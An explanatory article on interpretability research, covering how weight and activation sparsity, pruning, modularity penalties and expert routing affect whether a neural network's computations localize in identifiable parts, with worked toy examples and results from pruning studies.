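# How pruning, sparsity penalties, modularity penalties and expert routing change where a neural network computes

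## What does it mean for a computation to be localized, and how is that measured?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes down the steps that the trained network carries out. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps from the network's internals, and most of its work starts from networks trained only for performance. A smaller body of work changes the training, in the hope that each computation will take place in a few parts that a person can find and describe. Researchers hold most of the weights at zero, penalize activity or connections between distant parts, or send each input through only a few sub-networks. To judge whether these methods localize a computation, we need names for the parts of a network and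 a test for whether the computation is located in some of them.

### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in an ordinary ("dense") network each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls this "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

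The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds two updates to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give equations that amount to this:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

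Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the attention block, which moves information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head adds to the current token's stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Because the blocks only add to the stream, its final state equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the blocks contributed, apart from some rescaling. An experimenter can therefore delete one contribution and rerun the rest.

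### Features that share a neuron

The activations of a thousand neurons form a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a structure in that space that tracks some concept and influences related behaviour. In most work, this structure is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across neurons. When the direction lines up with one neuron and no other feature involves that neuron, the neuron responds to one concept and is called monosemantic. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

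A made-up example shows how this can work with few errors. Suppose that a neuron's activation, a, can be positive or negative. The feature "this text is French" adds 1 to a, and the feature "this text is a recipe" subtracts 1. In the next layer, one neuron computes ReLU(a) to detect French, and another computes ReLU(−a) to detect recipes. A French newspaper gives a = 1, which activates only the French neuron. An English recipe gives a = −1, which activates only the recipe neuron. The method fails only for a French recipe, because the two contributions cancel and neither neuron activates. If each feature occurs independently in one input in a hundred, both occur together in one input in ten thousand.

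Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. When five features were always active and the layer had two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, at first in opposed pairs like the French and recipe features above. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Representing more features than a network has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions, is called superposition.

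Superposition is a popular but uncertain explanation for the polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. A training rule that reduces superposition might not affect polysemantic neurons that arise this way.

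### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually small one in a transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights at zero. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels of the residual stream or of an attention head) and 9 edges (nonzero weights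 between nodes).

Evidence that a circuit does what its discoverers believe comes mainly from ablation, which means removing a part by fixing its activation at a constant and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a large body of text, which removes the variation between inputs but keeps the part's usual level of activation.

The choice matters because an ablation meant only to remove information can also introduce wrong information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such interventions on one scale, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false. At +1 a neuron carries its normal signal, at 0 it carries nothing that separates true from false, and at −1 it carries the signal of the opposite statement. For example, if a neuron's activation were 6 on the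 true statement and 2 on the false one, fixing it at 4, halfway between, would put it at 0 on the scale. Fixing it at zero while the network processes the true statement would put it at −2, so the rest of the network would receive a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself produces. Damage from that ablation would partly reflect this wrong signal. In the real models studied, the doses produced by both zero ablation and mean ablation varied from prompt to prompt, so ablation results from different papers should be compared with caution.

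### Keeping only these parts, or removing only these parts

An experimenter can use ablation in two opposite ways. Ablating everything outside a set of parts tests whether the set is sufficient for a behaviour. Ablating the set and leaving everything else alone tests whether it is necessary. If M is the network's score on the behaviour, the definitions in Barez and colleagues come to:

sufficiency = M(only the set kept) ÷ M(intact network)

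necessity = 1 − M(set removed) ÷ M(intact network)

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree when neurons are redundant. Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 when a string opened with a double quote and 0 otherwise, and a final step predicts a double quote whenever their sum is at least 1. A is sufficient because it still produces the prediction when B is set to zero, but it is not necessary because B does the same when A is set to zero. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, while searching for the smallest set that works would return either A or B, depending on where the search began. Only the pair passes both tests. If the final step required a sum of 2, each neuron would be necessary but not sufficient on its own.

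Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this to three attention heads that write the name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for candidates whose effect grows.

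They describe the eight as dormant backups that the removal activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating parts were already opposing the main signal and merely stop opposing it when it is removed. A dormant backup should respond only once the signal falls below some level, but most of the parts they measured responded nearly linearly as the signal weakened, including 68 of 81 directions in four larger models and seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit. They verified this linear response only within the normal range of activations, and they concede that another smooth curve might fit as well. On either account, removing one part at a time understates what the part does. But if the compensating parts oppose the signal, counting them as spare copies would overestimate how many times the network carries out the computation.

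In the strict sense, a computation is localized if a small, identifiable set of neurons, weights or modules carries it out, so that removing the set stops the computation and keeping only the set preserves it. This standard is demanding. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. It is also sensible to search again after removing a circuit, in case a backup remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, did this in four models and found almost nothing in what remained, though it notes that the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

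### Three things that can be sparse

"Sparse" means mostly zero or mostly unused, and papers apply it to different objects.

Weight sparsity means that most connection weights are exactly zero. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This sparsity is the same for every input, and it limits how many connections anyone has to trace.

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input, though the active neurons may differ between inputs. A network can have sparse activations even if every neuron keeps all its connections. The models of Gao and colleagues combine mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero, and much stronger weight sparsity.

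Expert sparsity occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each block of ordinary neurons with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output as y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is the router's score for it. Using only a few experts per token can save a great deal of computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) and uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, on a given token.

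A mixture-of-experts model can still have many connections to read, even though it uses only some of its experts on each token. Gao and colleagues point out that such a model is dense in its weights, because almost all of them are nonzero. An expert that is idle on one token is used on another, and the neurons inside each expert have as many connections as those in any dense block. Routing might produce a division of labour between experts, but whether training leads to one that a person would recognize is an empirical question.

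### Clusters of weights and divisions of labour

Modularity can likewise be structural or functional. A network is structurally modular if its weights form clusters with many connections within each cluster and few between clusters. It is functionally modular if the clusters perform different tasks and damaging one leaves the others' tasks intact.

A network whose connections are clustered into modules does not necessarily divide its work between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network from two modules of 25 neurons and gave each module its own image of a handwritten digit. Each module had to recognize its own digit and share roughly one bit about whether it was odd or even, a setup that strongly favours a division of labour. They then varied the number of connections between the modules and measured specialization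 in three ways, including ablation. A standard clustering score has a maximum of 0.5 in this network. Specialization was still weak at scores above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between modules exist, and it rose sharply only near the maximum. This result from a toy network shows that clustering can fail to produce specialization, but not how often it fails in larger models.

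Two tasks can also be partly separable along directions in activation space that don't line up with individual neurons, even when ablating groups of neurons shows no separation. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They trained small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two tasks with nothing in common. In networks that used the smooth function tanh instead of a ReLU, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Ablating groups of directions after a learned rotation of the activation space gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear map instead of the rotation gave 0.47.

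The optimization that found that angle required specifying in advance which two tasks to separate, which limits its use for discovering what an unfamiliar network is doing. The tanh networks had separable computations that were not localized in any set of neurons. Much of the appeal of sparsity and modularity constraints is that they might align such computations with parts that an investigator can list in advance.

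### Scores for how understandable a network is

An interpretability measure, or lens, is a score or method for judging how understandable a network is. Four kinds matter most for networks trained under these constraints.

- The share of units that match a labelled concept: researchers take data in which people have marked where each concept occurs, and count the neurons whose strong responses coincide with a mark.
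- Circuit size at a given loss: the number of connections that remain after pruning away everything a task can spare. Gao and colleagues prune until the error on the task reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer.
- Clustering of weights: how much more densely the weights connect neurons within groups than a random arrangement would.
- Descriptions tested on new text: a person or a language model writes down what a unit responds to, and the score reflects how well the description predicts the unit's activity on text that played no part in writing it.

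Each of these measures covers only part of a network. A neuron fails on the concept score if it tracks something outside the list of labels, even if its job is simple. Circuit size depends on which tasks researchers include, and it doesn't measure whether a reader can make sense of the surviving connections. Gao and colleagues call it "only a proxy for interpretability", and they checked three circuits by hand, spending roughly a researcher-day on each. Clustering ignores function, as the two-module network shows. A good description of one neuron may not explain what the rest of the network does with its output.

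These scores are proxies for legibility, which means that a person can describe the computation in a short statement that correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose a similar test of explanations, measuring whether people predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs better with the explanation than without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on the scores, which take little compute and are therefore also easy to use as training targets.

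For every constraint, we should therefore ask whether it localizes computation, by the tests of removal and isolation, and whether people understand the network better when its score improves. A network can score well on a measure while remaining just as hard to understand, for instance because the complicated part of a computation has moved somewhere the measure does not cover. Researchers call this gaming the measure, but it requires no intention, because training favours any change that improves the score, whether or not it makes the network easier to understand.

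## Why would a sparsity rule change where a computation sits?

Ordinary training rewards a network for its outputs, and many arrangements of weights give the same outputs. Some arrangements put each step of a computation in its own neuron, and others spread every step over all the neurons in a layer. If they all score equally well on the training objective, the random starting weights largely determine which one the network learns. A sparsity rule changes this by penalizing some arrangements more than others.

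### The same function in different neurons

A network with two hidden neurons and no ReLU can copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to its two outputs in more than one way. One solution uses the identity matrix in both layers, so the first hidden neuron carries x₁ and the second carries x₂. Another rotates the inputs by 45 degrees in the first layer and rotates them back in the second. Its hidden neurons carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so each depends on both inputs.

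| Total over both layers | Identity | Rotation and its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| L0: number of nonzero weights | 4 | 8 |
| L1: sum of absolute weights | 4 | 8 × 0.707 ≈ 5.66 |
| L2: sum of squared weights | 4 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |

For a rotation by any angle θ, the L2 total is 4(cos²θ + sin²θ), which is always 4. The L1 total is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is lowest when each neuron carries one input and highest at 45 degrees. An L2 penalty therefore favours neither solution, while an L1 penalty favours one input per neuron.

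A ReLU on the hidden neurons would also break the tie. If the inputs are never negative, the identity solution still works, but the rotated one fails whenever x₁ − x₂ is negative. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning its neurons differ from other directions in activation space. They add that features may still not line up with the neurons.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) analyzes logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs. It proves that when only a few inputs matter, the number of training examples needed with an L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Every rotationally invariant algorithm needs a number that grows at least linearly in the worst case. A learning algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs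 and the test input together leaves its prediction unchanged. Logistic regression has this property with an L2 penalty but not with an L1 penalty. Neural networks also have it if ordinary training starts from random weights with no preferred direction. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input among up to 1,000, the error stayed low with L1 but rose towards 50 percent, which is chance, with L2.

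Ng's theorem is about rotated inputs and how much data is needed, so it doesn't establish anything about hidden layers. Both cases involve the same algebra, in which a rotation preserves sums of squares but not sums of absolute values.

Gradient descent can also break the symmetry without an L1 penalty if each weight is written as a product of two trained numbers. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed this method in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, using logistic regression with more examples than inputs. With n examples and d inputs, of which s are relevant, rotationally invariant methods have an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n. The product form reduces the excess error to the order of s log(d)/n.

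### Three rules for removing weights

Let w be a weight, g the gradient of the task loss with respect to w, and η the learning rate. Ordinary training replaces w with v = w − ηg at every step, and sparsity rules then modify v.

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of absolute weights to the loss. A standard way to apply it is:

w ← sign(v) × max(|v| − ηλ, 0)

At each training step, an L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. A weight that would cross zero stops there, and it stays there as long as |g|, the size of the task loss's gradient for that weight, is at most λ. The penalty therefore removes connections that would reduce the task loss by less than λ per unit of weight, and it shrinks the connections that survive. An L2 penalty shrinks weights in proportion to their size, so they become small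 but rarely reach exactly zero.

Gradual magnitude pruning uses a mask, m, which is 1 for a surviving weight and 0 for a removed one:

w ← m × v

At intervals during training, the experimenter raises the fraction of weights to remove and sets m to 0 for the smallest weights. A common schedule for that fraction is s(t) = s_final × [1 − (1 − t/T)³], where t runs from 0 to T. This schedule removes many weights early, when many are unnecessary, and few near the end. The remaining weights keep their full size, and training can adjust them between cuts, but removed weights normally cannot return.

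A fixed L0 budget keeps the k weights with the largest magnitudes after every training step and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI's weight-sparse models use a rule of this kind. A removed weight still receives a gradient at the next step, and it returns if that one update puts it among the k largest.

Suppose four weights are 0.80, −0.30, 0.06 and 0.02 after the gradient step. With ηλ = 0.05, the L1 rule changes them to 0.75, −0.25, 0.01 and 0. Pruning half the weights, or keeping a fixed budget of k = 2, gives 0.80, −0.30, 0 and 0. Under pruning, the last two weights then stay at zero, but under the fixed budget either one could replace the second weight after an update larger than 0.30.

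Removing weights only after training is riskier, because the trained network may not be close to a sparse solution. If the copying network has learned a rotation of 10 degrees, four of its weights have a size of about 0.98 and the other four about 0.17. Deleting the four small ones leaves a network that copies each input at 97 percent strength, which a little more training would fix. At 45 degrees all eight weights have the same size, so size can't be used to choose which ones to delete. If both connections into one hidden neuron happen to be deleted, only one number can pass through the middle of the network, and retraining the remaining weights can't recover both inputs from it.

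### Which connections survive

Size is the simplest criterion for ranking connections, but other criteria can reverse the ranking. Suppose two connections feed into the same neuron. Connection A's weight fell from 0.80 to 0.50 during training, and it comes from a neuron whose typical activation is 0.1. Connection B's weight grew from 0.02 to 0.10, and it comes from a neuron whose typical activation is 5. The loss changes by 0.2 per unit change in the receiving neuron's input.

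| Criterion | Score | A | B | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | \|w\| | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Movement | growth of \|w\| during training | −0.30 | +0.08 | B |
| Input-weighted size | \|w\| × typical input | 0.05 | 0.50 | B |
| Gradient | \|w × g\| | 0.01 | 0.10 | B |

The movement score is high for connections that training is still strengthening, even if they are small. Input-weighted size estimates how much signal a connection carries, so it depends on the text or images used to measure typical activations, and a connection that matters only on rare inputs can score low. The gradient score estimates how much removing the connection would change the loss, so it also reflects whether the receiving neuron matters to the task.

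*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) gives evidence that the best criterion for choosing which weights to keep depends on when in training it is applied. Bebchuk and Shavit trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, where the weights' final patterns are known and readable. Early in training, a weight pattern's distance from a useful final pattern, and its movement towards one, predicted the final features better than weight size did. Size became a strong criterion later, after training had built much of the structure into the largest weights. Even then, keeping only the largest 25 percent of the weights in a layer reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725 in one run. Resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and retraining them raised it to 0.963.

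Their networks also illustrate a limit on every rule that acts on weights. Sparse weights align neurons with the coordinates of the incoming signal, even when those coordinates mix the original features. In these networks, a first matrix, C₀, mixes the input features before they reach the pruned matrix, W₁. The effective weights on the features are the product W₁C₀, so zeroing one entry of W₁ changes a whole row of feature weights. The copying network has the same problem if its inputs arrive already mixed, as (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Identity matrices are still the sparsest way to copy these inputs, but both hidden neurons then respond to both original features.

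It also matters whether the budget is layerwise, keeping a set fraction of each layer's weights, or global, ranking all weights in one list. Suppose one layer has weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the next has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Keeping half of each layer preserves a path through the network, but keeping the largest four weights overall deletes the whole second layer, so no signal gets through. The global ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each layer. Dividing the first layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the second's by 10 would cause the first layer to be deleted instead, even though the rescaling doesn't change what the network computes. Layerwise budgets avoid deleting a whole layer, but they force every layer to keep the same share of connections even if the computation needs most of them in one layer.

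### When features share a dimension

The copying network had a neuron available for each input. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues covers the case in which it does not. In symbols, it turns a list x of n features into m numbers, h = Wx, and then back into x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged and b is a list of trained constants. The loss is:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

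Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is present with probability p. Its value is uniform between 0 and 1 when it is present and zero otherwise.

With two features and one hidden dimension, the network can give the dimension to the first feature, W = (1, 0), or to the second, W = (0, 1), or have them share it with opposite signs, W = (1, −1). Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance r, which is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is guess the average value, p/2. If the features share, it makes an error only when both are present, and the error in each is then the smaller of the two values. Averaging over inputs gives:

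loss from dropping the second feature = r(p/3 − p²/4)

loss from sharing = (1 + r)p²/6

When the probability p that a feature occurs is small, the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p, but the loss from sharing is proportional to how often both features occur together. With equal importance and p = 0.1, dropping gives a loss of 0.031 and sharing gives 0.003. With p = 0.9, dropping gives 0.098 and sharing gives 0.27. If r is the second feature's importance relative to the first, sharing is better whenever p is below 4r/(2 + 5r). This threshold is 0.57 for equally important features but only 0.16 if the second is a tenth as important, because keeping a less important feature does less to offset the interference it causes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reports, from a different toy model, that features of similar importance were more likely to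 share.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between these arrangements, as predicted from the crossing of the two loss curves. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks arranged features in opposed pairs, with half a dimension per feature, over a wide range of feature frequencies. At other frequencies, they formed triangles (three features in two dimensions) and pentagons (five in two), in which a negative b suppresses small overlaps before they reach the output. The abruptness may be peculiar to this model, since *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied feature frequency in another small network and found a smooth transition from mostly monosemantic neurons to mostly polysemantic ones.

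The toy model determines whether features share dimensions, but not which neurons they use. Its output depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating the hidden layer leaves that product unchanged. Aligning the features with neurons requires something else, such as a penalty.

### Charging for activity and charging for weights

Suppose only one feature is present, with value 1, and its direction has length 1. If the direction lies along one neuron, the absolute activations add up to 1. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each has an activation of 0.1 and the total is 10. An L1 penalty on activations therefore pushes such a feature onto a single neuron, much as an L1 penalty on weights does.

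A weight penalty is more likely than an activation penalty to eliminate a rare feature. An activation penalty adds to the loss only when the feature is present, while a weight penalty adds the same amount however often the weights are used. If a feature occurs in one input in ten thousand, its benefit to the task is averaged over all ten thousand, but the penalty on its weights applies in full throughout.

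Penalties on total absolute weight and total activation don't count the features in a neuron. In the toy model, two features sharing a neuron with W = (1, −1) have a total absolute weight of 2, the same as when each has its own neuron. Total activation is also the same when the features occur separately, and it is lower when they occur together because they partly cancel. A limit on connections restricts sharing indirectly, because a neuron with two incoming connections can combine ten unrelated signals only if earlier neurons have already mixed them.

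Activity limits can also merge features that often appear together, since the network can then activate one unit for the pair instead of two. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this effect for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express another network's activations using few active units. In its analysis, the effect depends on how often the two features occur together, even if they are statistically uncorrelated.

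### Two features in one neuron by chance

A penalty on activity can itself produce polysemantic neurons, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) identifies regularization and neural noise as possible causes. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the work, explains the mechanism in a model like that of Elhage and colleagues, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature.

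At the start, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Training increases these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty reduces them all at the same rate, so weights above a threshold grow and the rest shrink. The threshold rises as the feature's weight vector approaches its full length, until only one neuron is still connected to the feature. This is usually the neuron that started with the largest weight.

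Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, which drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output separates them, as it did for the French and recipe features, so they can share the neuron. With n features, this predicts about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and about 4 in a network with 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well, so reducing sharing by adding neurons takes many more of them.

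The penalty in this model localizes each feature, since removing one neuron removes it. But when two unrelated features share a neuron, removing that neuron removes both. This result depends on training inputs that never contain two features at once, so that sharing a neuron does not increase the loss. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, sharing increases the loss in proportion to p², so training should tend to separate features that often occur together when there are spare neurons. It is unclear how often features share neurons by chance in large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the cause of polysemantic responses cannot be identified from the responses alone.

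### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

Squared activity, like squared weight, is unchanged by a rotation, but only if activations can be negative. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that requiring non-negative activations can give the lowest penalty to the arrangement in which each neuron carries one factor. For example, if two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary between −1 and 1, a neuron that carries e₁ alone needs a constant of 1 added to keep it from going negative. A neuron that carries (e₁ + e₂)/√2 can fall to −1.41, so it needs a constant of 1.41. For a pair of neurons, the squared constants add up to 2 if each carries one factor and to 4 if both are mixed, while the variation around the constants is the same.

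For neurons z = Me + b, the minimum average energy for a given M is:

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

Here a is the largest value of a factor, σ² is the factor's variance, and C is the total variance of the neurons. The theorem holds C fixed, because otherwise switching off every neuron would minimize the expression. With C fixed, only the second term can change, and it is zero exactly when no neuron depends on more than one factor.

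The theorem assumes independent factors with equal variances and symmetric ranges. A second theorem covers networks that receive a mixture of the factors and must reconstruct it. It requires the mixing to keep the factors at right angles and on the same scale. It also fixes the total squared weight of the readout, because otherwise a network could shrink its activations and enlarge the readout weights to compensate.

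Both theorems also assume that activations are linear in the factors. The published version of the second theorem omitted this condition, and a correction gives a counterexample with four ReLU neurons. These neurons represent the positive and negative parts of two rotated factors, so they need no added constants and use half the energy of the best linear arrangement. The energy would be the same with any other rotation or none, so minimizing squared activity again does not favor separating the factors.

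For ReLU networks, the evidence therefore comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks on linear mixtures of six factors and found that every layer separated the factors. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the factors, only the later layers separated them.

Replacing these constraints with an L1 penalty, on either activations or weights, did not separate the six factors. It makes sense that the activation penalty fails when factors are always present. If e₁ and e₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, their absolute activations add up to 1 on average with one factor per neuron, and to 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so the penalty slightly favours mixing them. If only one factor is nonzero at a time, the same rotation raises the total by 41 percent, and an L1 activation penalty did separate six categories that never occurred together. The weight penalty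 probably failed because a random rotation had mixed the factors before the network received them, so sparse weights would not necessarily line up with the original factors.

The energy argument doesn't require the factors to be fully independent. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when separating the factors uses the least energy in linear networks that reconstruct their inputs. A mixed neuron needs a large added constant only if the data contain cases in which both factors reach their extremes together. Without such cases, a smaller constant is enough and mixing can save energy. In one test, deleting a single extreme data point changed the best arrangement from separated to mixed. In nonlinear networks, too, removing combinations of extreme values caused far more mixing than adding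 correlations that left those combinations in the data.

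## Does pruning by weight size make a network easier to understand?

Magnitude pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights, is the simplest sparsity rule to apply to a trained network. The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that deleting these weights makes a network easier to understand by removing clutter that obscures what it computes. Pruning can make a network's wiring more clustered, but it has not reliably made neurons or circuits easier to describe. In language models pruned without retraining, it also damages features that researchers had already identified.

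### Units that match a concept

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might improve interpretability by removing weights that obscure a simpler function. It might reduce interpretability by forcing the network to compress its concepts into fewer weights. Or it might make no difference until accuracy drops.

They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, after training it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same weights at every position in an image and produces a map of where it responds. To count the units that match a labelled concept, they used a method called network dissection, with labels for various colours, textures, objects and scenes. It keeps the strongest 0.5 percent of a unit's responses and compares their positions with the pixels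 labelled for each concept:

overlap = pixels in both ÷ pixels in either

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 pixels and a unit highlights 200, of which 60 lie on the concept. The overlap is the 60 shared pixels divided by the 1,140 pixels in either region, or 0.053, so the unit passes even though 70 percent of the pixels it highlights lie outside the concept.

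In each round, Frankle and Bau removed the 20 percent of remaining weights with the lowest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. (In one place they mistakenly write that they removed the weights with the highest magnitudes.) After eight rounds, 16.8 percent of the weights were left. Down to that size, accuracy matched the original network's, and the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they scored stayed roughly level in all three runs. By this measure, pruning that far made the network neither easier nor harder to understand. Further pruning reduced both accuracy and the number of interpretable units.

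Although the number of interpretable units stayed steady, many individual units changed. After Frankle and Bau removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept, so only about 56 percent of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Retraining alone might have caused some of this change, but they did not compare the pruned network with an unpruned one retrained from the same early point.

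### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Bau took their resetting procedure from earlier work by Frankle and Michael Carbin, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a dense network contains sparse subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights.

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) examined tickets before retraining. They pruned ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, in eight stages, each time removing 40 percent of the remaining weights and resetting the rest to their random starting values. More neurons matched a concept as pruning proceeded, although the only change to the random weights was that more of them were zero. Neurons that had matched nothing came to match simple concepts such as colours, while texture detectors became less common.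 The mask carries information from training, because the trained weights determined which connections survived. But the count rose even though the surviving weights were random, so a higher count is weak evidence that a trained network's computation has become clearer.

In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks, deleting weights can create readable neurons. Their logical formulas consist of clauses, each true when all four of its inputs are true. A neuron that detects a clause has positive effective weights on all four inputs. Each effective weight is a sum over several entries of the pruned matrix, so deleting an entry can change its sign. For example, 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 is −0.1, but without the middle term it is +0.1. In one run, applying the final pruning mask to the untrained weights produced many more clause patterns and an accuracy of 0.856 before any retraining.

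Bebchuk and Shavit also compared networks with different widths and masks. For this comparison, they chose the ticket's weights by their estimated effect on the loss instead of by size.

| First layer | Nonzero weights | Accuracy | Clause patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 46 |
| 32 neurons, random half kept | 256 | 0.736 | 98 |
| 32 neurons, ticket | 256 | 0.767 | 107 |
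| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 106 |

The ticket had about as many readable patterns as the dense network of the same width. Most of its advantage over the 16-neuron network came from spreading the same number of weights over more neurons, which a random mask also does.

The ticket reproduced 53 percent of the dense network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20 percent for the random mask. When a pattern disappeared from one neuron, a pattern for the same clause often appeared on another. The mask therefore seems to preserve a set of features, but not always the neurons that carry them. That would fit the turnover in ResNet-50, but the toy networks are tiny, and Bebchuk and Shavit caution that their result may not carry over to larger ones.

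Pruning may also change which concepts a network uses for its decisions. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned classifiers of bird species and skin lesions. They then trained a simpler classifier to predict the same labels from named concepts read from each network's activations. For the house sparrow, a grey breast remained among the most important concepts, but a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upperparts and brown overall colour. For malignant lesions, the most heavily pruned network's top three concepts included a "typical pigment network", which the researchers consider clinically irrelevant to malignancy.

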